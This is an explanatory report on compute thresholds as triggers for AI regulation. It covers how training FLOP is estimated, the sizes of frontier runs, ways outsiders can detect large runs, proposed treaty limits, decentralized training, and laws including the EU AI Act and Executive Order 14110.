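# Training compute as a trigger for AI regulation: who can afford the largest training runs, and whether their growth is slowing

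## What is training compute, and how large is a frontier training run?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed to train an AI model. Since 2023, several governments have used it to decide which models need closer oversight. A developer takes on extra legal duties when a training run passes a set number of operations, which researchers call a compute threshold. The threshold is most often 10^25 (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) or 10^26, which is ten times as large.

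The case for compute thresholds rests on three beliefs: that the most capable models need the most computation, that only a few companies can afford it, and that such a large effort is hard to hide. Whether they hold depends on what counts as training compute and how people calculate it.

### Totals and speeds

A language model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them step by step until the model predicts text well. This mostly involves multiplying and adding numbers with fractional parts, and each such multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP.

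FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP/s measures operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate this with a single A100, an older Nvidia AI chip. It can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second, so a week at that speed comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. The notation is confusing because chip makers write "teraFLOPS" for trillions of operations per second, while many research papers write "FLOPs" for a total. The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP are totals, so a developer can reach them with many chips in a few days or with fewer chips over several months.

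### Pre-training, post-training and inference

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers train a general-purpose model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. This takes weeks or months and gives the model its general knowledge. Post-training is everything after that. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training procedure rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and programming, software can often check the answers.

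Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Inference compute does not count as training compute, although it now has a considerable effect on what a model can do. "Reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they use more computation on each question.

How much post-training adds to total training compute is less certain than it was. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and they recommended counting pre-training alone. The recitals to the EU's AI Act, however, include post-training in the count. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and inference, and that reasoning models also need more computation during training, so the 1% figure is probably unreliable for 2026 models.

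### Estimating compute from a model's size and data

For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, the standard estimate is:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used this rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each training token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, counts this step, called the forward pass, as two operations per parameter. The training software then compares the prediction with the real next token and works backwards through the model's layers to find how each parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass needs two calculations in each layer, one for the layer's parameters and one for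 the inputs from the previous layer. Each takes about as much computation as the forward pass, according to *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. So the backward pass adds four operations to the forward pass's two.

Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta released in 2024, is a convenient test because Meta published the figures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team at Meta, 2024) reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens of training text. Six times the parameters times the tokens is 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, and Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10^25.

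The rule omits some computation, mainly part of the "attention" mechanism, which relates each token to the ones before it and takes more computation as passages get longer. Using the formula in *CWM* and Meta's published dimensions, the omitted part is about 4% of the basic estimate for the 8,192-token passages that Meta used in most of pre-training. It would be about two-thirds of the basic estimate for the 131,072-token passages that Meta used only in a later stage. The rule is therefore accurate enough to show whether most runs fall above or below a threshold, but a run close to the threshold would need a more careful count.

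The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the compute used for inference. Inference requires only the forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Llama 3.1 405B would therefore have to process about 47 trillion tokens, three times as many as it was trained on, before its inference compute equalled its pre-training compute.

Many recent models are sparse, meaning that they send each token through only a few of their groups of parameters, known as experts. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, counts only the experts active for a given token when estimating training compute. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists a sparse model, Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters, nearly as many as Meta's model, and 17 trillion training tokens, slightly more than Meta's. Only 13 billion of its parameters are active per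 token, so its estimated training compute is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about one twenty-ninth of Meta's total. A model's advertised parameter count can therefore be a poor guide to whether its training compute exceeds a threshold.

### Estimating compute from chips and time

An outsider who does not know a model's size may still be able to estimate its training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that speed the developer achieves.

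NVIDIA lists the peak speed of its H100 chip, the usual yardstick, as 1,979 teraFLOPS for calculations in a common 16-bit number format. That figure assumes sparsity, a hardware shortcut that skips some of the multiplications. Without it, the chip runs at half the speeds listed in an earlier data sheet, according to a footnote there (NVIDIA, 2024). Jack Clark notes in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that the shortcut generally has no bearing on training, so the relevant peak is about 10^15 FLOP/s.

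In real training runs, chips operate well below their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical utilisation for large runs, and Meta achieved 38–43% with Llama 3.1 405B. At 40%, a cluster of 100,000 H100s performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second. It would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 3 days and 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. Meta reports 400 teraFLOP/s per chip on a smaller cluster of 16,384 H100s. At that rate, the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B would take about 67 days without interruption.

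The conversion also depends on the number format. An H100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so Clark, who assumes 8-bit numbers, needs about 35 million chip-hours for 10^26 FLOP, while the 16-bit calculation gives about 69 million. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation as equal to a 16-bit one. Clark also multiplies the resulting cost by 1.5 to allow for bugs and cluster failures, and a similar allowance for time would extend the 29 days to about 43. The published compute figure for a model normally covers only the training of its final version. It excludes failed attempts and earlier experiments, although research and development as a whole accounts for most of AI companies' spending on compute, according to Bengio and colleagues.

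Large companies own many kinds of chips, so analysts express their total capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100. Epoch AI puts the capacity of a data centre that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 700,000 H100-equivalents. If a developer could use all of that capacity for one training run at 40% utilisation, the run would pass 10^25 FLOP in about ten hours.

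### The size of current runs

A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, though some laws define the term by training compute instead. Most companies that build such models keep their training compute secret, so many of the available figures are estimates. Epoch AI grades its estimates by precision. It expects, with 90% probability, that the true value lies within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, 10 of a "likely" one and about 31 of a "speculative" one. Its figure for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about OpenAI's hardware and training time. In its list of models over 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI also marks its estimate for the later GPT-4o, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, as low-precision. The two common thresholds are only a factor of 10 apart, so it is often impossible to tell from such an imprecise estimate which of them a model has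 crossed.

The largest training run known to Epoch AI produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists training compute for older models, from a time when 10^24 FLOP was a very large run. On the hypothetical cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, OpenAI's GPT-3 would have taken about two hours to train and Grok 4 nearly five months.

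| Training run | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 100,000 H100s | Source of the FLOP figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 2 hours | *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* |
| Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10^24 | 9 hours | *UberWeb* |
| PaLM (Google) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 17 hours | *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* |
| *Lower threshold* | 10^25 | 3 days | |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 11 days | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
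| *Higher threshold* | 10^26 | 29 days | |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 145 days | Epoch AI |

Not every frontier model is that large. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, some considerably less (Chinese news report, IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says the figure includes post-training. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

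### What scaling laws predict

Developers spend so much on training because of an empirical pattern known as a scaling law. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, and Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as training compute rises, provided that the model's size and the amount of data suit the amount of compute. In their fit, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and lowering it by another 11% takes another tenfold increase. The pattern is regular enough for developers to plan large training runs from small ones. The Llama Team used experiments of at most 10^22 FLOP to choose the dimensions of a model trained with 3,800 times as much compute. Using these experiments and older Llama 2 models, it also forecast the large model's score on one benchmark of exam questions, and the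 forecast was only slightly too low.

Loss is an average over a great deal of text, so a lower loss does not reveal which abilities have improved. Bengio and colleagues describe how models became abruptly better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, and they note that researchers disagree about how predictable such jumps are. Heim and Koessler write that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. Risk also depends on who uses a model and on how well society can withstand misuse. Reinforcement learning further weakens the link between loss and capabilities, because developers measure pre-training loss before that stage begins. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer,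 made this point in December 2026.

### Getting more from the same compute

Scaling laws describe what happens when compute grows and methods stay the same, but in practice methods improve too. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a given amount of training compute produces, and it rises as researchers find better model designs, training procedures and data. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 study that estimated the improvement for language models at about 3 times a year, though the evidence is compatible with anything from 2 to 6 times. At the central rate, a result that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP in one year would take 10^25 two years later. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5 but which does better on a range of benchmarks.

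Effective compute combines the two trends by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen reference year. A run of 10^25 FLOP with methods three times as efficient as the reference year's therefore counts as 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw compute but much harder to measure. A developer can calculate raw compute from records it already keeps, but estimating the efficiency gain requires comparing models, and these estimates are still rough, ranging widely from 2 to 6.

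In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which gives the student some of the teacher's ability for a small fraction of the original effort. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. The method needs a strong teacher, so by their account it spreads advanced capabilities but does not directly extend them. The standard estimate of the student's training compute leaves out the computation that went into the teacher.

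### What a threshold is for

Because compute is an imperfect measure of risk, Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds should serve only as an "initial filter". The threshold separates the few models that deserve a closer look from the many that are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm. Regulators and developers then test these few models, and the results, more than the FLOP count, should decide which safeguards each model needs. Heim and Koessler compare this with American environmental regulation, where a contaminant above a set concentration triggers a full risk assessment. The wording of the EU's AI Act goes somewhat further, presuming "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP, but the main consequence is still that developers must evaluate the model and manage any risks they find.

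## Why is a very large training run a useful signal, and can outsiders detect one?

Regulators would ideally use dangerous abilities to identify the few models that deserve close scrutiny. But nobody can be sure what a model can do until its developer has trained and tested it, and by then someone may already have stolen it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives this as the reason governments have turned to compute, which a developer can report before training begins.

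Training also takes data, algorithms and skilled people, but a government would find these harder to monitor than compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) points out that anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and that nobody can take them back after publication. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do to control it. Computing needs physical chips, which take up space, use electricity and do one job at a time. The paper rates each input on how easily a government could detect it, deny it to someone and measure it, and on how few companies supply it. Compute rates "high" on all four, and no other input rates "high" on any.

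### Which parts of the case depend on how developers train models now

Some of compute's advantages as a regulatory trigger come from physics or the structure of the chip industry, while others depend on current training methods and prices.

The number of chips, their peak speed and the running time set a ceiling on the operations a developer could have performed, and better software cannot raise it. This physical limit supports the claim that regulators can count compute. The total for a single model is harder to determine, because someone has to decide which operations belong to it. Heim and Koessler note that no standard method exists, so two honest developers could report different totals for the same work. For example, one might leave out the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which the recitals to the EU's AI Act count toward the total.

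Physics also makes chips easier to control than software. Nobody else can use a chip while one user occupies it, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect an unwanted user. The small number of suppliers is a feature of the industry rather than of physics. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Belfield compares this with the nuclear industry, where the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, controls trade in goods with both civilian and weapons uses. Each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three.

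This concentration could fade, and Sastry and colleagues describe China's efforts to build its own supply chain. But it is unlikely to fade quickly, because new chip-making processes have historically taken decades to mature, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

Developers know in advance how much compute a large training run will use. The run ties up tens of thousands of chips, so a company has strong financial reasons to calculate the total beforehand from the planned size of the model and its data. This works well as long as most of the compute goes into one planned run. A developer that keeps improving a finished model with further rounds of reinforcement learning could cross a threshold without having planned to.

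Whether a threshold exempts small developers depends on the price of computation. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, assuming that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic. If the chips run at 40% of their 16-bit peak speed, the same rental price gives about $125 million for the larger run. Heim and Koessler also cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the cost of reaching any fixed threshold falls by a factor of ten in about seven years, and the threshold begins to apply to companies it was meant to exempt.

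Heim and Koessler's case for compute thresholds depends most on the link between compute and capability, which is also its least secure part. They call the link the most controversial part of their case, and it would weaken if developers moved to a different way of building AI. It also supports their claim that developers cannot easily evade a threshold. With a given set of methods, a company that cuts its training compute to stay below the threshold gets a weaker model. As methods improve, though, it can reach the same capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler count this as natural progress because nobody is actively evading the rule, but models below the threshold still become as capable as those once above it.

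Belfield writes that the case for his proposed institutions would be much weaker if scaling laws began to fail, if developers could not concentrate enough electricity in one place, or if algorithms or distributed training improved a great deal.

### What is visible from outside

Most compute laws rely on developers to report their own training runs. Outside evidence matters when a developer might not report, or when one country doubts another. The physical evidence comes from the energy a run uses. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts (MW) before cooling, storage and networking. That power has to reach the building, and nearly all of it leaves as heat.

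**Satellite images** show the building and its cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how each detection method performs as facilities get smaller. A site with the capacity of 10,000 H100s needs about 10 MW and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, yet it has rows of large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so the equipment looks out of place on a building that small. A site with the capacity of 1,000 H100s uses the same kind of cooling as hospitals and hotels. In a test, software that picks out data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones.

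The 10 MW limit comes from that single test, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. The limit also applies only if the owner is not trying to hide the site. They conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

These sizes correspond closely to the legal thresholds. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would take about 29 days to perform 10^25 FLOP and about 290 days to perform 10^26. Satellite images should therefore reveal most sites that could cross the higher threshold within a few months, unless their owners hide them. A site somewhat too small to spot reliably could still cross the lower threshold in that time. The images show only that the capacity exists, but a government can collect them without anyone's permission, often while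 the site is still under construction.

**Power records** are slightly more informative, because they show that the equipment is running. Data centres draw a high, steady load day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines do the same. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency sites, some of which can draw up to 500 MW. A 2023 estimate, probably an undercount, put the number of data centres above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325 worldwide. A steady 10 MW load therefore only narrows the search. The records also belong to electricity companies, so an investigator needs their cooperation, which a rival state would be unlikely to allow.

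**Chip sales** show who could carry out a large run. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. Another 1.1 million are in China with no named owner, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these with further work, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but a high one, because a million H100s at 40% utilisation would perform 10^26 FLOP in about three days.

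Who owns the chips is much better known than where they are. The large data centres that Epoch AI has identified individually, from permits, company documents and satellite images, hold only 15% of the chips. Smuggled chips are even harder to track because they may leave no formal record of sale. Sales records also don't show what buyers do with the chips.

**Cloud providers** know more about how chips are used. Most AI developers rent at least some of their chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rental market outside China. A provider knows who is paying, how many chips each customer rents and for how long, so it can calculate an upper limit on the customer's training compute. Heim and Koessler consider this a major advantage over testing a model's abilities, because the provider does not need to see the model, the data or any other trade secret.

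The United States planned to use this knowledge. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, included a "know your customer" rule that would have required American providers to report foreign customers who rented enough computing power for a very large run. It also told companies to report any cluster able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s, and its location. The customer rule would not have covered a company that trains on its own chips, as Google and Meta can, because there is no separate provider to check what the developer says. If a developer rents from several providers, a regulator has to combine their reports to see the whole run.

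Outsiders can also learn about a large project from the construction workers, engineers and suppliers involved, and several proposals for international agreements include protection for whistleblowers. Someone inside the company can say what the chips are doing, which outsiders can't learn from any of the physical signals. Smaller sites employ fewer people, so insider accounts also become less reliable as sites shrink.

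### Why training and inference are hard to tell apart

A regulator who has found a data centre still has to learn what is running in it. Satellite images of Anthropic's site in New Carlisle, for example, cannot show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, because both jobs can use the same chips, power supply and cooling.

Inference is also so common that almost any operator could plausibly say its chips are running inference rather than training a model. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates from before the chatbot boom that inference made up 60% of the energy Google used for machine learning and 90% of Amazon's machine-learning workload in the cloud. Most data centres also do work unrelated to AI, and AI chips can run climate models and other scientific calculations.

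Network traffic between chips is another clue. During pre-training, groups of chips work on different pieces of text and then exchange their corrections to the model's parameters, usually after every step, which produces heavy, regular traffic. But this traffic stays on the data centre's internal network, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, and external traffic is modest and irregular. An inspector would need the owner's cooperation or equipment on the site to observe the internal traffic.

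Reinforcement learning makes training harder to identify, even for an inspector with inside access, because the model must generate answers for the training procedure to reward or penalise, and generating them is inference. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains that this step takes more chip time than adjusting the parameters, because the chips spend much of it waiting for data from memory. In INTELLECT-2, the machines that generated answers used four times as much compute as those that updated the model, so an inspector who sampled chips from that run would mostly have found them doing inference. As developers shift more of their training compute to reinforcement learning, a rule that depends on separating training from inference becomes harder to check.

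Laws that only require a developer to report its compute can work despite this uncertainty, but an agreement that forbids large training runs while allowing inference cannot. Under reporting laws, the developer keeps records and faces penalties for false ones. According to Barnett, states that did not trust the available monitoring could demand to see everything that runs on the chips, or they could switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. Switching the chips off is reliable, but it gives up all the economic value of existing models.

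### Logs kept by the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to get evidence of the training run itself. (Chinchilla is a language model that Google DeepMind trained in 2022.) Built-in software would briefly pause each AI chip at random moments and copy the model's parameters from the chip's memory. The chip would keep only a hash of the copy, a short code that nobody can use to reconstruct the parameters but that anyone who has them can check for a match.

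The developer would keep a transcript of every large run, including the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector would pick chips at random, check them for tampering, read the stored hashes and ask the developer for the transcripts that explain them. Tests would then check whether a transcript could have produced the hashed parameters, without repeating the whole run or exposing the developer's secrets. A genuine transcript shows how much compute the run used, what kind of data went into it and how much of it was reinforcement learning. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that no owner could keep a secret stock.

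Random checks can work because a large run uses many chips, and one incriminating chip is enough. Suppose a rule forbids runs above 10^25 FLOP, and the owner of 100,000 H100s breaks it by performing another 10^25 FLOP beyond the limit within 30 days. Even at full speed, this takes about 3,900 chips, or 3.9% of the total. If each chip stores a hash every ten days on average, a given chip in the run has a 95% chance of storing at least one during the month. A chip picked at random therefore has about a 3.7% chance of containing evidence of the violation. The inspector has to check a little over 60 chips a month to be 90% sure of finding at least one that does.

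Smaller runs take many more checks to detect. With the same 100,000 chips, Shavit calculates 771 checks a year for a run of just under 10^25 FLOP and about 24,300 for one the size of GPT-3. He estimates that catching a 10^25 FLOP run anywhere in the world would take about 232,000 checks a year, or 232 inspectors if each handles a thousand. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Shavit's estimate assumes a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That equals 30 million H100s, about twice the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI reported worldwide at the end of 2025, so his estimate still covers the 2025 stock. But the inspection work grows in proportion to the stock unless the threshold rises too.

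The harder problems are technical. Shavit found no easy way for a chip to detect that it is training a neural network. Without one, owners would have to exempt some of their chips from logging, and the guarantee would cover only the chips they had agreed to let inspectors monitor. By 2023, owners had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features the scheme needs. More than three years later, Barnett writes that tools for telling training from inference still have to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations, and that they would have to withstand attacks by states. Chip-level logging is still being researched, so for now a regulator has to rely on developers' reports, cloud records and the outward signs of capacity.

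### Thresholds in proposed international agreements

An international ban needs stronger evidence than a domestic reporting rule, and it needs a threshold that inspectors can enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which, all from 2025, give numerical thresholds. *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, and *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would license large training runs and prohibit still larger ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, sets one strict limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, sets the lowest limits.

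| Proposal | Prohibited above (FLOP) | Licensed or monitored above (FLOP) | Limits on computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25, licence | Licence above 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25, licence | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given | None given |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22, monitoring | Monitoring above 16 H100s |

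The strict limits differ by a factor of a thousand, mainly because they have different purposes. A ban above 10^27 FLOP would leave every known model legal, since the largest known run, Grok 4's, used about half that much. It would stop the next large increase and leave room below the limit for licensed work. A ban above 10^24 FLOP would prohibit runs as large as some that companies completed in 2022, such as the one that produced Google's PaLM.

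Barnett, who builds on the proposal by Scher and colleagues, explains why the threshold is so low. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, other states can hardly verify that every copy has been deleted, and a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. The threshold therefore has to be below the compute needed to train any dangerous model, and it has to stay below as better methods reduce that amount. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If the higher estimates are right, the threshold needs a large margin.

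The capacity limits serve a different purpose, since an inspector can count chips before any training takes place. A cluster running continuously at Aguirre's ceiling of 10^20 FLOP/s would reach the prohibited total of 10^27 FLOP in about four months. At the ceiling Miotti and colleagues propose, it would take more than three years. Their limit makes a prohibited run impractical on any legal cluster, but under Aguirre's, someone still has to check how long the cluster has been training one model. The limit of 16 H100s is stricter still, since 16 chips at 40% utilisation would take about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP.

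Stricter limits would in theory give more protection, but they are much harder to enforce. Even the licensing limits on capacity correspond to only roughly 1,000 H100s at peak speed for Aguirre and 100 for Miotti and colleagues. Satellite images can reliably reveal only much larger sites, with about 10,000. A regime that depended on finding 16 chips could not rely on physical searches and would need nearly complete records of who owns the world's chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to fail as the threshold falls. Tracking new chips and monitoring known sites remain more effective because inspectors start from chips they already know about.

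### Training spread over many sites

All these methods work best when a training run takes place at one large site. Developers keep their chips together because the chips have to exchange corrections during training. In the simplest method, this means sending as much data as the model itself contains at every step. Epoch AI calculates that using this method over home internet connections to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years.

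Newer methods need far less communication between sites. In one of them, DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before combining its changes with those of the others. The original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges, with only a small loss in performance. Sites can also compress what they send. However, training this way uses compute less efficiently. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one site to eight was as harmful as dividing the training compute by 1.5. By extrapolation, a run on 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a centralised one.

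How training across several sites affects regulation depends on the size of the sites. A large company could link a few very large data centres to get around electricity shortages. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a feasible 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would draw about 800 MW, some 80 times the level at which satellite detection becomes reliable, so a regulator would have little trouble finding them. The difficulty would be legal, because a rule for clusters in a single data centre, like the one in Executive Order 14110, could treat the sites separately. Epoch AI expects companies to build multi-gigawatt single sites first, and growth so far is consistent with this. According to its *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

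Training over the public internet is harder to oversee because each participant may have only a handful of chips. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that the researcher Ege Erdil considers it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers. The article also suggests that training across several small data centres might work.

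Since then, the internet runs have grown. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what it calls the largest collaborative run of this kind. Anyone could join or leave without approval, and a scoring system rejected useless or dishonest contributions. The sites exchanged changes every 30 steps and compressed them by a factor of more than 146. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, so the standard formula gives about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. On standard tests it performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. The organisers expected each participant to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are newer than the H100, so these were not hobbyists with home computers.

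Cruz later claimed the record in *Orion-100B*, which reports an early run of a 100-billion-parameter model on individual older chips spread across many locations, at about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre. A dense model of that size would still have to process about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, about 15 times as many as Covenant-72B did.

These runs are still small by the standards of current laws. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the compute at the 10^25 threshold and about a thousandth of what Grok 4 used. But they are already large enough to be a problem for the strictest treaty proposal. Covenant-72B used 48 times the amount at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring, and about half the amount they would ban.

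Whether the gap will close is uncertain. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the compute of internet-based runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. If both rates held, internet-based runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will hold, mainly because volunteers would have to assemble so many chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have completed a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A network as valuable as Bitcoin's could in principle reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that internet-based runs are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. The lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP is much easier to reach, since a run with 20 times the compute of Covenant-72B would almost exactly meet it.

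That forecast concerns open networks of volunteers and small companies. It is less informative about a government or rich company that owns many medium-sized sites and wants to avoid oversight. Epoch AI argues that frontier companies have little reason to train over the internet, because a large data centre is more efficient. This is convincing as long as large data centres are legal, but under a strict ban, a determined violator might accept the inefficiency.

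Barnett discusses several possible responses. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would restrict the size of the models they can handle. This would be less effective against methods that divide one model among many sites, as Orion-100B does. Governments could also lower the size at which a cluster needs monitoring, but they would then have to inspect many more owners. Internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, although Barnett accepts that a skilled adversary might evade this. Intelligence agencies could also search for such projects directly. Under an international ban, Barnett would also restrict research into distributed training. He notes that both leading AI companies and smaller groups continue to publish such research.

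His more immediate advice is to keep AI chips in large, trackable data centres. Governments could limit direct sales to small buyers and give them access through the cloud instead. This would be easier to do now than later, because chips are hard to recover once they have spread to many owners. It would also leave small developers dependent on a few large cloud companies, which is a drawback for a policy that people defend partly because it spares small developers.

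## Which laws use a compute threshold, and what does crossing it trigger?

The European Union has a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP in force, and California has one of 10^26 FLOP. New York and Illinois have passed related laws that take effect at the start of 2027. The EU and California both let developers do the counting, but they differ on which operations to count and on what a developer must do after crossing the threshold.

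### Executive Order 14110 and what followed it

The US threshold of 10^26 operations comes from Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required developers to report to the federal government on any model trained with more operations than that (Federal Register, 2023). They had to describe how they protected the model's parameters from theft and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Until official guidance on such tests existed, the shared results had to include any on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself.

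For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general threshold. These models are usually much smaller than general language models, so the general threshold would not have covered them.

The order's reporting rule for computing clusters covered those with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, but only if the machines were in one data centre and connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. Such a cluster could train a reportable model in roughly a month.

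The order's numbers were provisional. The Secretary of Commerce was supposed to replace them and then update them regularly, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Two other American measures with a threshold of 10^26 operations also failed. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required safety plans for models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule from January 2025, would have required licences to export the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the Trump administration withdrew it that May.

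Federal policy has since moved away from compute. Under Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities determine whether it is a "covered frontier model", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency makes the decision. The order's text in the Federal Register describes a voluntary framework for developers.

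### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has two levels of duties for general-purpose models, and compute helps determine whether each applies. The details are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). These guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

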